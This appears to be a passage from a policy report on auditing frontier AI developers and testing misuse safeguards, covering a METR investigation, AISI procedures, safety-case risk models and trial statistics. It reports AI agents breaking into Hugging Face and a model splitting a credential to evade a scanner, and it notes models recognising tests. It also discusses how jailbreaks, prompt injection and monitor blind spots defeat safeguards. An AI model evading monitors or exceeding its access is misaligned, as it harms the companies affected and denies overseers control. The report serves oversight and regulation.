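| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also operational records and technical systems |
| Made public | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
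| After a bad finding | No delay to any activity | Some activities wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some activities wait until the company complies in key areas |

The minimalist version is very weak because a company could fail the review, truthfully announce that it had undergone one, and release its model on schedule. This is close to the cosmetic compliance that Krawiec described. Homewood and colleagues offer the minimalist review as a starting point that requires few resources, and it could still alert a board to a problem, but outsiders should not treat it as evidence of compliance.

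### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR listed what independent investigators of such incidents would need (summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) described what two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had been able to obtain from OpenAI.

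| What METR called for | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, over three visits |
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small amount of activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
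| Searches of the training data | None, because the causes in training were out of scope |

OpenAI set the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they worked together. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the agents had compromised its systems, or whether its planned fixes would work. A regulator would probably ask about these first. METR examined OpenAI's monitoring separately, so the August report is not a judgment on the company's safeguards.

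OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main research model was trained and used. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Readers have to trust them on this, though having that statement is better than redaction without comment.

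Refusing a fee does not make an evaluator fully independent. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits, which it needed to analyse the transcripts. Its larger conflict of interest was that it wanted to be invited back. In a footnote, the investigators acknowledge worrying that their report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

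OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader one. To check how much was still missing, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to match each to a transcript. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message channel. They could not rule out that agents had altered some of the records without leaving a trace.

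The investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyse it. The model made errors and sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably. The investigators did not catch it lying but were not confident they would have. The report is still good evidence of what the agents did and said to each other. The investigation comes closest to level 1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, because it was short, covered one incident and depended on OpenAI for the records.

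### The case against wider access

Every person who can see a model's weights or a company's security plans adds to the risk of a leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an insider at Amazon's cloud business who found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to take data from the bank Capital One.

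Companies already manage the risk of leaks when they give access to financial auditors, security testers or potential buyers. They can make auditors work on site, record every file they open, and divide sensitive material so that nobody sees all of it. Secure computing environments could let an auditor test a model without being able to copy it, and hide the test questions from the developer. Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but only on small systems outside production. For now, the risk of leaks is a fairly strong reason not to hand over the weights of a leading model, but a much weaker reason to withhold logs, test results or a version with its filters off.

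Trade secrets are harder to protect because an auditor can't forget how a company trains its models. Confidentiality agreements and waiting periods before auditors join a competitor reduce the problem, though long waiting periods would shrink an already small pool of experts.

Audits seem affordable for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would equal 0.2 per cent of $500 million, the revenue at which SB 53's main duties begin. The estimates may be too low for complicated cases, since METR used about $400,000 in credits in six days. Smaller companies could struggle, because some audit costs don't depend on company size.

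The shortage of auditors is a more serious obstacle. Brundage and colleagues think only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. Requiring deep audits of every developer immediately would probably lead to rushed audits. They suggest training academics, letting specialists work under a lead auditor, and creating a non-profit body to inspect auditors' work using government-approved standards. A regulator could also require audits of only the few most advanced developers at first, then extend the requirement as more auditors qualify.

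Employees may keep quiet even when auditors are allowed to interview them. Homewood and colleagues note that staff may fear retaliation, or stand to lose money if a bad finding delays a release. Anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection can help. Asking for logs as well as interviews also lets an auditor compare what staff report with the records.

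## What an evaluation requirement must test

Even an independent auditor with full access has to know what to test and what counts as passing. The British government's AI Security Institute has published a procedure for testing misuse safeguards. Its researchers and several collaborators have also worked out how a company could use the results to decide whether to release a model. A regulator could base much of an evaluation requirement on this work.

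### Five steps for testing a safeguard

Under the AI Security Institute's procedure, the developer first restates the requirement as something the safeguards must prevent and names the attackers it has in mind. It then lists its planned safeguards in three groups. System safeguards, such as filters, stop people who already have access from getting harmful output. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep dangerous users out. Maintenance safeguards, such as rewards for reporting jailbreaks, keep the others effective. The list helps an inspector notice what is missing. For example, if a company has strong filters but no maintenance plan, its safeguards might work well at release and then steadily weaken. The procedure does not cover theft of the model, which needs its own rules.

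In the third step, the developer gathers evidence from red-teaming, fixed sets of requests and automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect some of this evidence or assess what the developer collected. The developer then plans regular reassessments, because people keep finding new jailbreaks. Finally, the developer explains in writing why the evidence and the plan are sufficient, ideally shares the explanation with outside reviewers, and publishes a version with sensitive details removed.

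A developer could follow all five steps and still set itself a very low standard. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses this problem by discussing which measures to use and what thresholds to set for a given level of risk.

### From a test result to a release decision

The institute's answer is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. In the example, the novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and a project counts as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer has to show that releasing the assistant adds no more than a chosen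 amount of expected harm, T, measured, for example, in deaths or financial damage per year.

Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each red-teamer gets past the safeguards and how long this takes. Graders score the answers from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). The red-teamers earn large sums for succeeding and have no financial stake in the company. Banning their accounts would keep interrupting the test, so the developer instead adds to a red-teamer's recorded time whenever they would have been banned. A separate team tries to get around the identity checks to estimate how much time to add.

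The result is E(r), the time an attacker needs to get r requests past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues use it in a model of how attackers behave:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The developer calculates this risk with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with the protected one. (One printed equation uses the unprotected assistant's curve for the case with no assistant, but the definitions make the intended formula clear.) Safeguards change p(t) by making each attempt take longer:

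p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

where Q is the number of requests an attacker would make per day without safeguards.

Suppose an attacker needs 60 days and 120 requests to succeed with the unprotected assistant, and getting around the safeguards adds half a day per request. The attempt then takes 120 days. Suppose also that 30 of every 100 attackers would persist for 60 days, only 5 would persist for 120, and everyone who persists succeeds. The safeguards then prevent 25 successes per 100 attackers. If one of those 100 would have succeeded with no assistant at all, the protected assistant still adds four successes.

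If the attacker can find a universal jailbreak in two days, all 120 requests go through and the attempt takes 62 days instead of 120. The safeguards would then deter almost nobody. A developer that reported only the average success rate per request could miss this, which is a good reason to measure how long a safeguard delays an attacker.

Clymer and colleagues add three rules for the developer. It must not release an assistant whose estimated risk is above T. After release, it must keep paying a red team to look for weaknesses, including on black markets. If the team finds one that would push the risk above T, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month. In a simulation with example numbers, every safeguard suddenly failed, but risk took three months to cross T because each attack needed so much work. A month would be far too slow for an agent that can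 break into a company within days. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle such fast-moving harms.

They also describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and the argument relies on expert judgement at seven or more points. One supporting claim is that AI models do not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That claim looks weaker now that AI models recognise tests more often, but this matters less here than it would elsewhere, because an AI model would also need a motive to help a novice build a weapon. The toy model is still more useful than a success rate alone, because a critic can change one assumption and see whether the release decision changes.

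### Results with and without the safeguards

A low rate of harmful answers can mean that the safeguards work or that the model doesn't know anything dangerous. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should therefore test every model both with its safeguards and without them. The two results together suggest different decisions:

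| | The protected model refuses reliably | The protected model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| The unprotected model lacks dangerous abilities | Probably safe to release, even as a download | Probably safe now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| The unprotected model has dangerous abilities | Possibly safe as a controlled service, if nobody can steal or retrain it | Unsafe to release until the safeguards improve |

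*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) reports a version of this test on four models. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75 per cent of a set of chemistry questions correctly. But when the researchers rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. The models are now old, and because the researchers had no versions without safeguards, they had to measure knowledge with questions too harmless to trigger a refusal. The comparison still separates two models that a knowledge test alone would have rated about equally dangerous.

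A regulator would need to define "without safeguards" carefully. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had reported tests "without guardrails" in which the model still refused some requests, so the results probably understated what the model could do. They want developers to test a copy of the model that helps with every request it can. They would also require developers to give the results to approved government bodies, even when publishing the details would be risky.

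Newer figures show that how much safeguards help can vary widely. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, working in a web browser, followed 31.5 per cent of malicious instructions without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them, a reduction of about 98 per cent. For the older Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its graphical interface, VentureBeat reports attack success rates after 200 attempts of 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them, a reduction of just over a quarter. The tests differ too much to rank the two products, but the safeguards tested with Opus 4.6 did little against a persistent attacker.

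The same comparison works for written instructions. *Enmo Safety* (2026) tested an added layer of safety rules on six models and found a statistically significant drop in unsafe behaviour on only two. On Gemma 4 31B, for example, the rate fell from 10.2 to 3.6 per cent. Whether the rules had flagged an attack did not predict whether the model behaved safely, so a log showing many triggered rules would have been poor evidence of protection. Each result comes from a single run, and the other four models may have improved by amounts too small for the test to detect.

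Neumann and colleagues warn that rules about the text of system prompts may produce "weak or non-functional safeguards" unless regulators also require robust evaluation. They recommend that companies test the whole stack of instructions together, record and justify each change, and meet clear thresholds before release. They also oppose standard wording unless someone has shown that it works across different systems. A regulator should therefore specify the behaviour it wants and let each company find the words that produce it. Neumann and colleagues would have specialists turn the regulator's aims into prompts and check the effects.

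### Seven properties to measure

A safeguard can do well on one measure and fail on another, so an evaluation requirement should name each property separately.

| Property | Measure | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| It runs everywhere the rule requires | Share of required configurations in which a planted request triggers it | A filter in the chat application but not in the developer interface |
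| It reduces harm | Rate of harmful results on the same tasks with the safeguard on and off | A prompt or filter that changes nothing |
| It withstands adaptive attack | Share of tasks that attackers defeat within a stated budget, and the time they need to find a universal jailbreak | A defence that stops only known attacks |
| It leaves harmless use alone | Share of harmless requests blocked, in ordinary traffic and on sensitive subjects | A chatbot that refuses everything |
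| It holds in different settings | Results for each language, for long conversations and for agent tasks, including the worst | Protection only for short questions in English |
| It survives updates | Change in the results after each event on a named list | A new prompt or filter that weakens an old protection |
| Someone responds when it fails | Hours from a planted failure to an alert, to containment and to a repair | An alert that nobody acts on |

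An inspector can check that a safeguard is running by sending each product a request that the safeguard should block. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting on each major configuration rather than once per model, because access tiers and platforms may have different protections. In a small example published by Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where the system prompt included safety instructions, than through the developer interface with no system prompt. A requirement to test each configuration should also cover internal tests, because OpenAI's monitors were off during the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

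Testers have to measure blocked attacks and blocked harmless requests at the same setting. In one test in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), GPT-5.2 caught 81.5 per cent of phishing emails but blocked 22.2 per cent of legitimate ones. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that a detector can be good at ranking attacks above harmless requests but catch few attacks at the strict settings a product needs. Testers should first fix an acceptable rate of false alarms, then report how many attacks of each type the detector catches, because good results on plainly worded attacks could hide that it almost never recognises those written in cipher.

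Developers sometimes accept false alarms deliberately. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that its filters block to catch dangerous ones. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), the company announced that an update had reduced the number of biology questions it diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. This helps nurses and students, but a regulator would also need to know whether more of the dangerous requests now get through.

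An average across settings can be just as misleading. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts on Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, while a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time in the graphical one. Testers can check different languages with collections such as *BabelSafe* (2026), which covers 13 language settings. Long agent tasks need tests that last as long as the real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that split a login credential into two disguised pieces so that a scanner would not recognise it, then reassembled them. A monitor that judged each action separately could have approved every step.

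Changes to the model's weights, system prompt, filters, tools or hosting should trigger a retest. So should developments outside the company that can change what users get from a model, such as AISI's examples of new agent software and new ways around safeguards. Even a small edit can matter. In *Enmo Safety*, removing or rewording clauses that told models to be helpful if no warning sign was present did not measurably change unsafe behaviour, but it raised four models' refusal rates on harmless tasks by 4 to 28 percentage points. A full red-team exercise after every edit would be too expensive, but a company could run a short fixed test after each change and repeat the adaptive attacks after major ones.

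Testing response times requires a drill. OpenAI paused internal use of its long-running model after it misbehaved, added monitoring of whole sessions, and replayed some of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI built the safeguards after studying these failures, so a regulator should also plant a failure that the company has never seen.

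### How many clean trials are enough?

If a safeguard fails with probability p on each trial, n independent trials are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer for small p is roughly

p = 3/n

If 300 trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. If testers see one failure in n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

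At a 1 per cent failure rate, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has about a 99.3 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). A product could therefore pass 300 trials in a row and still be nearly certain to fail against one persistent attacker.

Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero events do not prove a treatment harmless and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those were independent samples of real use, then by the same rule up to 2.3 per cent of scenarios could still be vulnerable. The usual formula for an error bar, √(p(1 − p)/n), would give zero and suggest certainty. *Don't Use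 the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

The test can be much weaker if the trials are not independent. Suppose the 300 trials are 30 requests, each in ten languages, and the model always treats the ten versions alike. The testers then have only 30 independent results, and the bound is about 10 per cent instead of 1. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions made the margin of error on one reading test more than three times larger. Developers should report how many distinct requests they tested as well as the total number of prompts.

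Risk may also be concentrated in a few requests. If one request in 10,000 always gets a harmful answer, a random sample of 300 will miss it about 97 per cent of the time, but anyone who finds it can reuse it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance that each test request produces a harmful answer, even when the first answer is safe, and then extrapolates from the ten riskiest requests. Its misuse forecasts used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, and 86 per cent of them came within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is impressive for such a small test, but the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies.

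Repeated attacks are not independent either. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan test in which the success rate was 4.7 per cent for one strong attack, 33.6 per cent for ten attempts and 63 per cent for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for 100. Some targets were probably much harder than others, so extra attempts helped less than they would have if independent. An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than independence predicts. Testers should therefore measure success at the full attack budget instead of calculating it from the rate for one attempt.

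The formula also does not account for better attackers. After 6,000 attempts to hijack an AI system failed, Willison (2026) warned that this was no guarantee against "a more sophisticated approach".

### Rewriting a vague clause

Suppose a law contains the sentence "appropriate safeguards shall be in place". For the weapons rule, a regulator could replace it with this:

> This rule covers every version of the model that customers can reach, including through hosting companies. The safeguards must stop a person with no scientific training beyond school from obtaining a usable method for making any substance on the attached list. The regulator selects an independent team of ten experienced testers and pays it from a levy on providers. The team confirms that the safeguards run in every version and attacks the version with the weakest protection. Each tester has 40 hours, a description of the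 safeguards, and as many attempts as they can make in that time. The regulator draws 100 tasks from a private collection, covering at least five languages, long conversations and agent tasks. A copy of the model without safeguards must be able to complete each task, and two qualified chemists or biologists judge whether an answer is usable. The system fails if the testers succeed on more than two tasks, or if the safeguards block more than one in 1,000 ordinary requests or more than 5 per cent of a set of legitimate questions about medicine, chemistry and biology. When the regulator reports a new jailbreak without warning, the provider must block it and its close variations within 48 hours. The team repeats the attacks every six months, after any major change to the model, prompt, filters, tools or hosting, and after anyone publishes a universal jailbreak that works on the model. If the system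 fails, the provider limits the affected service to vetted users until it passes a test with new tasks.

The numbers are illustrative, and the regulator would need to justify them. If the tasks were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent after two successes in 100. The tasks are not independent, but this makes a universal jailbreak easier to detect, because it would succeed on most of them and the product would clearly fail.

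This threshold may be too strict for now. AISI's experts have broken some of the best-protected systems within hours, so 400 hours of work would probably defeat most current products. A regulator that did not want to restrict them all could require a minimum time to the first universal jailbreak and raise it each year. The regulator could use a model like Clymer and colleagues' to estimate how much delay would deter the attackers that concern it.

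The judges need a definition of "usable" before the test starts. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that a researcher sent Anthropic examples of dangerous answers supposedly from Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some came from elsewhere and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Without an agreed definition and a neutral judge, a company and its critics can look at the same answer and disagree about whether the safeguard failed.

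### Objections to fixed tests

Providers will aim at any threshold that affects whether they can sell a product. The regulator can limit this by keeping the tasks private, replacing them regularly and letting the testers invent new attacks. A provider could still concentrate on the listed substances and neglect others, so the testers should spend some of their time on substances it doesn't expect.

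Numbers also go out of date. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly reached the top of the publicly described benchmarks that developers use most for biological risk. Legislators could put the seven properties in the law and let the regulator update the figures in a separate schedule. Each figure could have an expiry date, which would force the regulator to review it. GovAI recommends making requirements stricter as models offer more help with biology, even before the models reach the next official risk category.

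Publishing a full test could give attackers a list of useful questions and working jailbreaks. But if a company keeps everything secret, nobody outside can tell whether its test was sound. Epoch AI found that the methods and results of many biological tests are very opaque, and doubted that concern about dangerous information fully explains the secrecy. Companies can safely publish the attack budget, the number of tasks, the threshold and the result. They can give the tasks and successful attacks to the regulator, and publish a description of each weakness after repairing it.

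Some decisions will still need judgement. A test can't determine how much expected harm a society should accept in return for a useful product, or whether 100 tasks represent the ways someone might build a weapon. An industry body's report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), makes no claim about the best combination of safeguards because how to measure their resistance to new attacks is still being researched. A regulator should therefore be able to reject a product that meets every numerical requirement if testers find a serious danger those requirements don't cover. It should have to publish its reasons, because otherwise companies would again have to guess what "appropriate" means.

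Small companies can reasonably object to the cost of testing. At $150 an hour, the 400 hours of attacks in the rewritten clause would cost $60,000 before anyone judged the answers. But most small companies build on someone else's model, and they could rely on the developer's results for any safeguards they leave unchanged. A clinic that adds its own prompt and patient records would need to confirm that the developer's filter still runs, then test what it has added. Automated attacks can be cheap, and companies could share a collection of tasks instead of each writing its own.

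A company of any size that removes the developer's safeguards, or hosts a dangerous model without any, should pay for the full test, because an attacker can get the same weapons recipe from a small company as from a large one.
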